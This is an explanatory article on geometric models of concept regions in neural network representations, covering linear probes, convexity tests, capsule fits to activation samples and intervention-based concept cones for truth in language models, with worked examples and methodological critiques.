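# Geometric models of concept regions in neural network representation spaces

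## Concepts as directions and as regions

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. A geometric model of a concept region is a simple shape, such as a cone or an ellipsoid, that encloses the points for inputs that share a property. These inputs might be photographs with a dog in them or occurrences of the word "dollar". Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside trained networks, fit these shapes to learn how a network stores a concept and how training changes this.

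### Points, lengths and angles

A neural network is made up of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. A layer's output for one input is called an activation vector. Language models first split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has its own activation vector at every layer. In the smaller networks that researchers study, these vectors often have 768 entries.

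A layer's representation space is the space of its activation vectors. Each image or token is represented by a point in this space. A network with twelve layers has twelve such spaces, and the same concept can be represented quite differently in each.

*Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a yes/no label on a dataset. The samples labeled "yes" are the positive samples, and their activation vectors at one layer form a cloud of points that represents the concept. This definition is thin because it does not require the network to use the concept, so even a random label produces a cloud.

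The norm of a vector x, written ‖x‖, is its length. For x = (3, 4), it is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, so for x and a = (1, 0) it is 3·1 + 4·0 = 3. Dividing the dot product by both norms gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors, here 3/(5·1) = 0.6. The cosine distance is one minus the cosine, here 0.4. It ranges from 0 (same direction) through 1 (a right angle) to 2 (opposite directions). Doubling x to (6, 8) doubles its norm but doesn't change its cosine distance from a.

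A half-space is the set of points x on one side of a flat boundary, where w·x > b for a fixed vector w and number b. With w = (1, 0) and b = 2, the boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 2, and the half-space is everything to its right, including the point (3, 4).

### The linear representation hypothesis

Most work on concepts inside language models starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept is a direction in representation space. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that people mean at least three things by this. Some mean that the vector from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the vector from "man" to "woman". Others mean that a linear classifier can detect the concept from the activations. Still others mean that adding a fixed vector to the activations changes the concept, for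 instance switching the output from English to French.

These ideas are connected at the last step of a language model. The model has a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ(y) for every word y in its vocabulary, and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). If all male/female word pairs differ along one direction, the dot product of λ with that direction gives the log-odds for every pair, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair, which is the form of a linear classifier. Park and colleagues proved a matching result for interventions, that moving λ along a suitable direction raises the probability of the target concept without affecting any concept that can vary independently of it. They found evidence of such directions for a variety of concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model.

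Their paper also gives a reason for caution when measuring angles. If one stretches or shears the space of λ and applies the compensating change to the word vectors, every output probability stays the same, but angles can change. For example, halving the second coordinate of (3, 4) changes the cosine distance between it and (1, 0) from 0.4 to about 0.17. Training therefore does not single out one correct notion of angle, so any region defined by cosine distance depends on which notion is chosen. Park and colleagues proposed one under which concepts that vary independently are at right angles, and estimated it from the covariance of the word vectors, but they admit that their principle leaves a family of choices open. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations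 they treat as the same.

Linear probes are the usual tool for this approach. Researchers collect activation vectors for positive and negative samples and train a linear classifier on them. The classifier has a vector w and a threshold b, and its decision region is the half-space w·x > b. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, cites Gurnee and Tegmark's linear representations of place and time, and Marks and Tegmark's "truth direction", which separates true from false statements across topics. However, a probe will use whatever predicts the label. Park and colleagues note that if the French texts in the training data are mostly about men, a probe for French can also learn to detect maleness.

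Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not need labels. An SAE is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that a single dictionary entry corresponds to something a person can name, even where the raw activations mix several meanings. Someone then has to work out which entry, if any, matches a given concept.

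Directions fit some concepts better than others. Male/female is a natural contrast, so it makes sense to represent it as a difference between two vectors, but *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) points out that "is an animal" has no obvious opposite. The paper extends the earlier theory to such concepts and reports right angles between levels of a hierarchy and polytopes (flat-sided solids) for categories. The post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes what this shows, because it finds the same right angles and polytopes practically everywhere, including where they should not appear. This is a good reason to test any geometric claim by applying the same method to an arbitrary set of points.

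### Where samples lie and which directions act

A probe tests whether a flat boundary can separate positives from negatives, while a region model describes where the positives lie, how widely they spread, and what else lies among them.

Half-spaces, cones and balls can classify the same points differently, even in two dimensions. Suppose the positive samples cluster tightly around (10, 1) and the negatives around (10, −1). The half-space of points with a positive second coordinate separates them perfectly. But the cluster centres are only 0.02 apart in cosine distance, so a cone around the positives' direction also includes the negatives unless it is extremely narrow. The half-space is unbounded, so it includes points far from any sample, such as (−50, 3). If negatives instead surround the positives on all sides, a ball can isolate the positives but no half-space can.

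Tang and colleagues complain that earlier researchers mostly posited a geometric structure, or probed for one, without estimating the region a concept occupies and checking the estimate. This fairly describes much of the work on directions, but they also cite earlier studies that approximated such regions as ellipsoids.

The word "cone" appears on both sides of this divide. An angular cone is the set of all points within a fixed angle of one axis, and it describes where samples lie. A polyhedral cone is the set of all non-negative combinations of a few basis directions. In intervention studies it describes which directions change the model's behaviour when researchers add them to the activations or remove them. In two dimensions the two can coincide as shapes: the non-negative combinations of (1, 0) and (0, 1) fill a quarter of the plane, which is also everything within 45 degrees of (1,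 1). With more dimensions an angular cone is round and a polyhedral cone has flat sides. (Park and colleagues use "cone" for something smaller still, the positive multiples of a single vector.)

Whether a cone contains effective directions or samples matters more than its shape. In the earlier example with clusters at (10, 1) and (10, −1), adding (0, 2) moves a negative sample to the positive side, so (0, 1) is a direction that acts on the concept. But no sample lies near that direction. Its cosine distance from the centre of the positives is 0.90, so the two are almost at right angles. Finding a cone of directions that change the model's behaviour is therefore a separate task from fitting a cone around the concept's samples.

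### Convex regions in cognitive science

The idea that a concept occupies a region comes from the study of human thought. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces represents an object as a point whose coordinates are qualities such as hue, brightness, temperature or pitch, with similar objects close together. *Criteria of naturalness in conceptual spaces* quotes his 1990 proposal that a property is "natural only if the region is convex". A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members x and y stays inside it, meaning that the set contains tx + (1 − t)y for every t between 0 and 1. According to *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024), he based the proposal on experimental evidence of how people divide up colour space and on the ease of learning convex regions.

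If concept regions are convex, a learner can generalize beyond its examples. Once two shades count as red, every shade between them does too. A simple learning rule that produces convex regions is to store one typical example, or prototype, per concept and assign each new point to the nearest prototype. When the squared distances from a point x to two prototypes are compared, the term ‖x‖² cancels, leaving a linear condition on x that defines a half-space. Each concept's region is the intersection of such half-spaces, and an intersection of convex sets is convex. For the same reason, "red and round" is convex if "red" and "round" are, though "red or round" may not be.

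Hernández-Conde (2016), in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, listed ways in which the convexity thesis could fail. For example, the nearest-prototype rule gives non-convex regions under some measures of distance. *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (2018) argues for the weaker requirement that regions be star-shaped, meaning that each has a central point from which the straight line to every member stays inside the region. Gärdenfors, in *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, replied that the mere possibility of failure is no objection. He agreed that prototype theory on its own predicts only star-shaped regions, but argued that convexity is a bolder empirical claim that gives his theory most of its content. That seems right, but it means that convexity has to be tested separately in each new kind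 of space.

### Testing convexity in trained networks

*Towards Grounding Conceptual Spaces in Neural Representations* (2017) proposed that the internal space of an image-generating network could serve as a conceptual space. In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) built two measures of convexity and applied them to networks for images, body movement, speech, text and medical images.

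The first measure follows the definition directly. It takes two inputs that the model assigns to the same class, places ten evenly spaced points on the line between their activation vectors at some layer, and feeds each point through the remaining layers. The score is the share of the ten that the model also assigns to the class. The second measure replaces the straight line with a path through real data. It links each data point to its ten nearest neighbours, finds the shortest path between two points of the same class, and scores the share of intermediate points that belong to the class. Direct neighbours score 1, and pairs with no connecting path score 0. A class made up of two separate clumps can score high on the first measure and low on the second, while a curved band of points can do the reverse. Across classes, the two scores correlate at 0.57.

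Both scores were well above chance in all five domains. With random labels, the graph score is about one divided by the number of classes, and every network scored higher. Fine-tuning (further training on the labelled task) generally raised convexity. In the movement network before fine-tuning, the straight-line score rose from about 80% in the first block to 100% in the last.

The final 100% is guaranteed because the last layer computes a linear score for each class and picks the highest, which makes each class region an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex. Only the earlier layers' scores are evidence of convexity, and beating random labels there is a weak test, since almost any labelling that follows the natural clusters in the data would pass it.

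Tětková and colleagues also asked whether a class that is more convex after general pretraining is easier to learn later. They compared each class's convexity in the pretrained network with its recall after fine-tuning, recall being the share of the class's members that the model gets right. They call the association strong. The correlations are 0.22 for the graph measure and 0.24 for the straight-line measure, which correspond to about 5% of the variation in recall. The *Supplementary Materials* (2025) to the later version in *Nature Communications* break the relation down by domain, with a straight line fitted to graph convexity in the last layer:

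| Domain | Pretrained network | Classes | Variation in recall explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | data2vec | 1,000 object types | 7% |
| Movement | ResNet on wrist accelerometer data | 4 activity levels | 69% |
| Text | RoBERTa | 20 newsgroup topics | 12% |
| Speech | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 spoken digits | 1% |
| Medical images | I-JEPA | 8 blood cell types | 18% |

The one large figure is based on four classes. The figure for all domains together is 27%, but it pools convexity scores that the researchers say are not directly comparable across domains. In their university's announcement, *Peeking inside AI brains*, Jensen (2025) writes that the more convex the regions are, the better the model will learn the task, which is a much firmer claim than the numbers support. Some separate support comes from *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, in which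 Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found that convexity in vision networks correlates with how well the networks match human behavioural data.

The regions in the 2023 tests are decision regions, the sets of points that the model assigns to each class, rather than the clouds of truly positive samples. For the pretrained networks, the researchers trained a linear layer on top of the frozen network to make the assignments. On the image dataset ImageNet, that layer classified 47% of the validation images correctly, so more than half of the images in its class regions belonged to other classes. A convexity score also doesn't give a region's position or width. A fitted shape can give both without being convex. For example, the capsule of Tang and colleagues is an angular cone with a minimum and maximum length. It excludes the points nearest the origin, so the midpoint between two of its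 shortest vectors can fall outside it.

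## Fitting a capsule to a concept's samples

A capsule fit needs only a concept's positive samples and their activation vectors at one layer. A few lines of arithmetic give the region's direction, width and range of lengths, without any training. In a September 2026 preprint, Tang and colleagues fitted about 260,000 capsules this way, one per concept and layer, across several image and language models. They promise to release their code on publication. By early October, no revised version or independent replication seems to have appeared.

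In three dimensions, the capsule of Tang and colleagues looks like a filled ice-cream cone without its tip. It differs from two other uses of the word. In ordinary geometry, a capsule is a cylinder with a rounded cap on each end. In capsule networks, an older design for image recognition, it is a group of neurons whose joint output describes an object's pose and other properties.

### Choosing the samples

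The image concepts come from Visual Genome, a dataset of photographs in which people drew boxes around objects and regions and named them. An image counts as positive for "dog" if a box labeled "dog" covers at least 1% of the image. For each of 1,000 concepts, Tang and colleagues kept the 100 images in which the box covers the largest share of the image. The median box covers 30% of its image.

Because of this selection, the capsule for "dog" describes photographs that a dog dominates, and it need not contain a street scene with a dog in one corner. The held-out test images come from the same 100, so a good result on them is no evidence about small or distant dogs. Each sample is a whole photograph, so a picture of a dog on a sofa can be positive for both "dog" and "sofa", which makes the two regions overlap. The concepts are the annotators' words, so "zebra" and "zebras" are separate concepts,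 and the list includes words like "behind", "ready" and "west" that hardly name anything visible.

For text, Tang and colleagues built mostly what they call lexical concepts, which group occurrences of one word, or of several related words, across different contexts. Eighteen come from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and cover arithmetic operations, units such as dollars and minutes, and recurring entities such as people. Another 1,026 come from general English prose, books and news reports. They cut each text off at the relevant word and took the activation vector there.

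Grouping samples by word guarantees some clustering. A language model looks up each token in a fixed table before its first layer, so every occurrence of "cell" starts out as the same vector. In the early layers, the cloud is therefore tight because the samples share a spelling, whatever the word means in each case. Later layers mix in the preceding text, which can separate a cell in a biology article from a cell in a spreadsheet, though both are positives for the same concept. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, object to treating concept representations as stationary. They model a concept as a cloud of points and the effect of context as a vector field, which gives each point an arrow showing where the context moves it. If that is right, the width of a lexical concept's region depends on the variety of contexts in the corpus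 as well as on the word.

The remaining 43 text concepts are semantic categories from SemCor, a collection of texts in which annotators labelled word meanings by hand. *A Semantic Concordance*, by Miller, Leacock and colleagues, describes the plan to link every substantive word in the Brown Corpus of American English to the appropriate sense in WordNet, an electronic dictionary. According to Sketch Engine's *SemCor* page, the result covers 352 texts. A program later converted the labels to a newer edition of WordNet. Different words can share a category and one word can fall into several, so shared spelling alone can't explain why a concept's samples lie close together. But the concepts depend on how WordNet divides meanings, and their samples include any labelling mistakes. An error rate of 2% would put one wrong sample, on average, into a fitting set of 50, and a single sample can move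 a capsule's boundary a long way.

### Computing the axis, span and norm band

Tang and colleagues used 50 samples for each fit in their main experiments and kept another 50 for testing. Given activation vectors x₁, …, xₘ, the procedure has five steps:

1. Divide each vector by its norm, x̂ᵢ = xᵢ/‖xᵢ‖, which leaves only its direction.
2. Average the results: r̄ = (x̂₁ + … + x̂ₘ)/m.
3. Rescale the average to length 1: a = r̄/‖r̄‖. This is the axis.
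4. Take the largest cosine distance between a sample and the axis: s = maxᵢ (1 − a·x̂ᵢ). This is the axis span.
5. Take the smallest and largest norms, n_low = minᵢ ‖xᵢ‖ and n_high = maxᵢ ‖xᵢ‖. These are the ends of the norm band.

The capsule is the set of points x with 1 − a·x/‖x‖ ≤ s and n_low ≤ ‖x‖ ≤ n_high. It contains every sample used to fit it.

For example, the samples (4, 3), (3, 4) and (6, 8) in the plane have norms 5, 5 and 10. Dividing each sample by its norm gives (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.8). Their average is (0.667, 0.733), which has length 0.991, so the axis is about (0.673, 0.740). The first sample is 0.018 away from the axis in cosine distance, and the other two are 0.004 away. The span is therefore 0.018, and the norm band runs from 5 to 10.

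The point (5, 5) lies inside this capsule because its norm is 7.07 and its cosine distance from the axis is 0.001. The point (12, 16) has the same direction as two of the samples, but its norm of 20 is too large. The point (5, 0) has an acceptable norm of 5, but its cosine distance of 0.33 is far beyond the span.

The first step weights every sample equally in computing the direction. Without it, (6, 8) would count twice as much as (3, 4) because it is twice as long, and the axis would move to about (0.655, 0.756). If the directions cancel exactly, r̄ is zero and there is no axis.

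The axis minimizes the average cosine distance to the samples, but not the largest distance. The average is 1 − ‖r̄‖, or about 0.009 in the example. An axis along (1, 1) would enclose the same three samples with a span of 0.010 instead of 0.018. A fitted capsule is therefore usually wider than necessary, but its axis can be computed from a formula, without searching for the narrowest cone.

Spans are easier to picture as angles. A span s corresponds to an angle of arccos(1 − s) between the axis and the edge of the cone, so a span of 0.018 is about 11 degrees and a span of 0.655 is about 70 degrees. For narrow cones, doubling the angle roughly quadruples the span.

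A cone that reaches 70 degrees from its axis covers 39% of all directions in the plane, but fewer than one in a billion billion in 768 dimensions, because almost all directions there are nearly at right angles to any given axis. The cone may still not be selective, because a network's activation vectors are rarely spread evenly over all directions, and a large part of them may fall inside it.

### Span and norm curves

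The span depends only on the sample farthest from the axis. Tang and colleagues add two curves to show how the other samples are distributed inside the boundary. The span curve F_s(t) is the share of samples whose cosine distance from the axis is at most t, for t from 0 to s. The norm curve F_n(t) is the share whose norm is at most t, for t from n_low to n_high. In the example with three samples, the span curve jumps to two thirds at 0.004 and stays there until 0.018, where it reaches 1.

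The main example is the concept "stripes" at layer 12 of CLIP ViT-B/32, a network trained to match images with captions. The span is 0.655. The span curve has two steep rises with a flat stretch between them, so the samples form one group closer to the axis and another farther out, with few in between. The norm curve climbs smoothly, so the samples split by direction but not by length. The curves don't show what distinguishes the groups. An obvious check is whether one group is mostly striped animals and the other mostly striped clothing.

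A flat stretch in the span curve is good evidence of separate groups, but groups can exist without one, because the curve shows only how far samples are from the axis, not where they lie around it. Suppose half the samples point at 20 degrees in the plane and half at 70 degrees. The axis lies at 45 degrees, so every sample is 25 degrees from it and the curve makes a single jump. The "stripes" groups show up because they lie at different distances from the axis.

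A curve that rises late does indicate a broad spread of directions, as Tang and colleagues say, but the spread need not come from different kinds of example. Suppose every vector for a concept is one fixed vector of length 10 plus independent random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each of 768 coordinates. The noise is small in each coordinate, but its total length is about 0.5·√768 ≈ 14. Nearly every sample therefore lies at a cosine distance of roughly 0.35 to 0.48 from the axis. The span curve stays at zero over a long range and then rises steeply, even though there is only one cluster and the middle of the cone is empty.

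### How a few samples set the boundary

The most extreme samples set the capsule's boundary, so Tang and colleagues tested how much the capsule would shrink if percentiles replaced the extremes. They kept the axis, set the span to the q-th percentile of the cosine distances, and set the norm band to the central q% of the norms. Setting q = 100 gives the original capsule.

At q = 95, the mean span fell to between 0.71 and 0.83 of its full value, depending on the type of concept, and the mean width of the norm band fell to between 0.74 and 0.78. With 50 samples, the 95th percentile leaves out only the two or three that point farthest from the axis, so they account for 17% to 29% of the span. For a concept as wide as "stripes", that cut would lower the angle from 70 degrees to between 58 and 63. Lower percentiles shrank the capsule further, but the initial cut to the 95th percentile made the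 largest difference.

Capsules with percentile boundaries are more selective but miss more unseen positives, so Tang and colleagues kept the extremes. At q = 95, a capsule may contain only about 90% of the fitting samples, because the angle limit excludes about 5% of them, the norm limits together exclude about 5%, and these may be different samples.

The number of samples also affects the boundary, since a larger set is more likely to include an extreme case. In a separate experiment, Tang and colleagues refitted capsules to 796 image concepts with different numbers of samples, at three layers in each part of four models. The models were two sizes of CLIP, along with Qwen2-VL-2B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, which each attach an image encoder to a language model.

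| Part of the model | Mean span, 25 samples | Mean span, 100 samples | Angle for the 100-sample span |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.146 | 0.175 | 34° |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.214 | 0.265 | 43° |
| Qwen2-VL, image encoder | 0.412 | 0.530 | 62° |
| Qwen2-VL, language model | 0.398 | 0.478 | 59° |
| LLaVA, image encoder, summary vector | 0.273 | 0.323 | 47° |
| LLaVA, image encoder, patch vectors | 0.646 | 0.745 | 75° |
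| LLaVA, connector to the language model | 0.507 | 0.640 | 69° |
| LLaVA, language model | 0.482 | 0.665 | 70° |

Every mean span grew, by between 15% and 38%. A span of 0.5 from 25 samples therefore does not describe the same concept width as a span of 0.5 from 100 samples, and comparisons make sense only between fits that use the same number of samples. The two rows for LLaVA's image encoder show that a concept's width also depends on which vectors are measured. The encoder produces a vector for each small patch of the picture and a summary vector for the whole, and the region is far wider in the patch vectors, even though the network and the concepts are the same.

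The axis is more stable than the boundary because every sample contributes to it. When Tang and colleagues fitted two capsules to separate sets of 50 samples from the same concept, the axes were 0.014 apart on average, or about 10 degrees. With 5 samples in each set, the axes were 0.115 apart, or about 28 degrees.

### Cones, balls, bands and boxes

Tang and colleagues compared the capsule with four other shapes that are just as easy to fit. In the table, d is the number of dimensions, and the last column shows the result of fitting each shape to the earlier samples (4, 3), (3, 4) and (6, 8), then testing the points (5, 5), (12, 16), (5, 0) and (6, 3).

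| Shape | Fit | Numbers needed | Points inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule | Axis, span and norm band | d + 3 | (5, 5) |
| Cone | Axis and span only | d + 1 | (5, 5), (12, 16) |
| Ball | Centre at the samples' mean, radius reaching the farthest sample | d + 1 | (5, 5), (6, 3) |
| Band | Smallest and largest norm only | 2 | (5, 5), (5, 0), (6, 3) |
| Axis-aligned box | Smallest and largest value of each coordinate | 2d | (5, 5), (6, 3) |

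A capsule restricts direction and length separately. A cone restricts only direction, so it extends outwards without limit, while a band restricts only length, and its two numbers describe a shell around the origin that may contain samples of every concept. A ball restricts both with a single radius, so a large ball could mean that the samples point in many directions, vary in length, or both.

A box has the most parameters and can give each coordinate its own range, but it generalizes poorly in many dimensions. With 50 fitting samples, a new sample has about a 4% chance of falling outside the observed range on any given coordinate, and to be inside the box it must fall within the range on all of the hundreds of coordinates. The fitted boxes contained only about 1% of unseen positives.

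With its extra norm limits, the capsule separates positives from negatives only slightly better than the plain cone does, so the main argument for using it is that it is easy to interpret. Tang and colleagues chose the shape for "simplicity and interpretability" and don't claim that concepts must have this form. They accept that an ellipsoid may fit more closely, but they want a handful of quantities that they can compare across layers, models and stages of training. This seems a reasonable trade, as long as nobody treats the fitted shape as a discovery about the network.

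### Consequences of the definition

A capsule depends on where the origin is, because angles and norms are measured from there. Adding (100, 0) to the three samples leaves the distances between them unchanged, but they become (104, 3), (103, 4) and (106, 8), which all point in almost the same direction, so the span drops from 0.018 to about 0.0004. A ball or a box would move with the samples. Researchers who subtract the average activation before fitting will therefore get different capsules from those who don't.

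A capsule is also generally not convex, because it has a lower norm limit. In the worked example, the midpoint of (4, 3) and (3, 4) has a norm of 4.95, just below the limit of 5, so it falls outside the capsule. A good capsule fit is therefore not evidence for Gärdenfors's claim that natural concepts are convex. A capsule with a span s of at most 1 is still star-shaped, which is a weaker requirement, if n_high·(1 − s) is at least n_low. In that case, the straight line from the point at distance n_high along the axis to any member stays inside the capsule.

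The cone has the same span in every direction perpendicular to its axis. If the samples spread widely in one of those directions and hardly at all in the others, the capsule uses the widest spread for all of them and includes a lot of empty space. Tang and colleagues criticize other interpretability methods for not directly showing a concept's anisotropy, meaning how unevenly it spreads in different directions. Capsules and the span and norm curves do not show it either.

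The fit uses no negative samples, so unlike a linear probe's boundary, a capsule stays the same however many of them lie inside it. Fitting a capsule to a random label's samples still gives an axis, a span and a norm band.

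## Finding cones of directions by intervention

A capsule does not show whether the network uses the concept. To find out, researchers change activation vectors while the model runs and observe the effect on its output. The directions that change the output as intended can also form a cone, but it is polyhedral rather than angular. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, introduced a way to search for such cones. They studied how chat models decline requests and reported cones of up to five dimensions. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, then applied the method to true and false statements.

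### Adding and removing a direction

Let v be a direction of length 1 and x an activation vector. Adding v gives x + αv, where α sets the strength. Removing v gives x − (v·x)v, which has no component along v. With x = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), adding at strength 2 gives (5, 4) and removing gives (0, 4).

A cone of dimension k has basis vectors b₁, …, bₖ of length 1, all at right angles to one another. It contains every vector λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ whose coefficients are zero or positive, apart from the zero vector. In a concept cone, every direction must have three properties:

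1. Adding it strengthens the behaviour, and a larger α strengthens it more.
2. Removing it weakens the behaviour.
3. Removing it leaves the model's output on unrelated inputs almost unchanged.

Both papers require only that the effect increase with α, not that it be proportional to α. They exclude negative coefficients because reversing a direction should also reverse its effect. They require the directions to be orthogonal because the search could otherwise return several near-copies of one good direction, which would be mistaken for a cone of many dimensions.

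### The fitting loop

The search turns each property into a loss, a number that is low when the property holds. For truth, Yu and colleagues used prompts that ask the model to answer "Yes" or "No" to a statement. The addition loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model answers "Yes" to a false statement after v is added. If p is 0.9 the loss is 0.11, and if p is 0.1 the loss is 2.30. The removal loss uses the same formula, with p as the probability that the model answers "No" to a true statement after v is removed. The retention loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's output distributions on general instructions with and without the intervention, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

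The network's own weights stay fixed, and only the basis vectors change:

1. Start with k random basis vectors.
2. Draw random directions from inside the cone and compute the weighted sum of the three losses for each.
3. Compute the same sum for the basis vectors themselves.
4. Move the basis vectors a small step in the direction that lowers the total loss.
5. Restore the right angles and unit lengths, then go back to step 2 until the loss stops falling.

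Step 5 uses the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which subtracts from each basis vector its components along the earlier ones and rescales the result to unit length. For example, if the basis vectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) before this step, the procedure subtracts (0.6, 0) from the second and rescales the remaining (0, 0.8) to (0, 1).

Step 2 should sample every direction in the cone with equal probability, for example by drawing k numbers from a normal distribution, dropping any minus signs and rescaling the list to length 1. Wollschläger and colleagues avoided the simpler method of taking random weighted averages of the basis vectors because, after rescaling, that method would favour directions close to the basis vectors.

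Every direction in the cone is supposed to work, so a good average over the sampled directions isn't enough. Suppose that in a two-dimensional cone, only the component along b₁ affects the model's answer. Removing a direction at an angle θ from b₁ takes away a fraction cos²θ of that component. If losing a quarter of it is enough to change the answer, every direction within 60 degrees of b₁ succeeds. Those directions make up two thirds of the cone, so the average success rate is 67% even though removing b₂ has no effect. The problem is visible only in the worst samples, which lie near b₂. Wollschläger and colleagues note that the basis vectors form the boundaries of the cone and tend to degrade first, which is why step 3 tests them separately.

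### Truth cones in five language models

Yu and colleagues searched for truth cones in three Qwen2.5 models and two Gemma 2 models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They used short factual statements from three datasets, about cities, chemical elements and animals. The models answered almost all of them correctly before any intervention. Adding a direction from the cone makes a model treat a statement as true, so the model answers incorrectly if the statement is false.

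The search began with a single direction at each layer. These directions worked best at the last token of the prompt, between about 60% and 75% of the way through the network, so the search for larger cones focused on those layers. The main measure is the answer-switching rate, the share of correctly answered statements that the model gets wrong after a direction is removed. The table gives this rate in percent, averaged over 64 directions from each cone.

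| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

The three larger models keep high rates up to five dimensions, but the two smallest do not. Yu and colleagues suggest that extra dimensions in the small models capture unrelated features. That could explain Gemma 2B's steady decline, but not Qwen 3B's rise from 45% with two dimensions to 79% with four. A four-dimensional cone contains many two-dimensional ones, so the two-dimensional search probably missed a better cone. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that no good cone exists.

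The high rates also call for caution. Yu and colleagues describe drawing the coefficients from a uniform distribution and rescaling the result. If each coefficient is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, this procedure favours the middle of the cone. In five dimensions, it samples directions at the centre about 56 times as often as directions at a basis vector, so the test mostly misses the regions where a cone is most likely to fail. Yu and colleagues also don't report using separate statements for fitting and testing. With five vectors of thousands of entries each, the search could easily fit peculiarities of the three small topics.

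A bigger problem is that the losses do not separate truth from agreement. A direction that only makes "Yes" more likely would also satisfy them, since adding it would turn "No" into "Yes" and removing it would turn "Yes" into "No". Yu and colleagues found similar results with "true" and "false" as the answers, and noticed that models free to use any word sometimes replied in another language, with "Sí" or "Nein". This shows that the effect is not tied to one English word, but a general tendency to agree would produce the same results. A better control is to ask the model to say "Yes" when a statement is false. Adding a truth direction should then produce "No", while adding an agreement direction should still produce "Yes". None of the prompts printed in the paper reverses the answers this way.

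Removal had small side effects: on 200 general instructions, such as summarizing or rewriting a text, the mean KL divergence was between 0.026 and 0.045 in the four models listed. These do not include Qwen 3B, one of the two models with unreliable cones. The researchers had already discarded cones whose basis vectors exceeded 0.1, so the low figures partly reflect that selection.

Yu and colleagues also compared the basis vectors with the difference in means, which is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. In Gemma 9B, one basis vector of each cone had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference in means, and the others had cosines smaller than 10⁻⁸. Two random directions in a space of this size would typically have a cosine of around 0.02, so the fitting procedure almost certainly imposed these nearly exact right angles. They are therefore no evidence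 about how the model represents truth, although Yu and colleagues present them as confirmation that the difference in means captures only one facet of it.

Yu and colleagues used the same search on a dataset of 10,662 movie-review sentences and found no meaningful cone for sentiment. For toxicity, they could not find even one valid direction from which to generate training targets. They fitted each truth cone to a single model, so the abstract's claim that learned cones generalize across architectures can only mean that the method works in more than one architecture.

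### The single-direction objection

A two-dimensional concept cone can exist even if a model's answer depends on only one direction. Suppose the answer depends only on the first coordinate of a point in the plane. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, and adding either of them, or any direction between them, raises the first coordinate. Rescaled to length 1, these two directions are the basis of a two-dimensional cone.

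The following calculation, which comes from neither cone study, extends the example to four dimensions. Suppose that a single direction r of length 1 produces the whole effect, and that r = (b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄)/2 for four orthonormal basis vectors. Each basis vector then has a cosine of 0.5 with r. Any direction of length 1 in their cone has non-negative coefficients whose squares add up to 1, and its cosine with r is half the sum of those coefficients. The sum of non-negative numbers is never smaller than the square root of the sum of their squares, so the cosine is at least 0.5. Adding any such direction therefore moves the activation along r at least half as far as adding r itself, and doubling α makes up the difference.

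Removal is a sharper test because it has no strength setting. If the activation's only component within the span of the four basis vectors is along r, removing v takes away a fraction (r·v)² of that component, which is only a quarter when v is a basis vector. Repeating the removal at later layers takes away no more of the original component, though the layers in between may respond to the change.

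With k basis vectors, the lowest cosine can be at most 1/√k. The table shows how much of the component along r each removal takes away.

| Dimensions of the cone | Lowest cosine with r | Removed by the worst direction | Removed by a uniformly sampled direction, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 33% | 76% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 25% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 20% | 71% |

The worst case gets much weaker as dimensions are added, but the average barely changes, which makes the high averages for truth hard to interpret. If losing most of the component along r is enough to turn "Yes" into "No", one direction could account for nearly all the switching in the larger models. Removing each basis vector by itself would be more informative. In this arrangement, r points along the sum of the basis vectors. Subtracting each basis vector's component along r and testing the remainder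 would also be more informative, because the remainder should have no effect if only r matters.

The objection holds more widely for small changes. Let g be the gradient of the model's score for "Yes", the direction in which the score rises fastest. Adding αv for a small positive α changes the score by about α(g·v), so every direction with a positive dot product with g raises the score somewhat. Any number of basis vectors, up to the dimension of the whole space, can meet that condition at once. A cone's dimension therefore depends partly on how large an α the researchers allow and how easily the model's answer flips.

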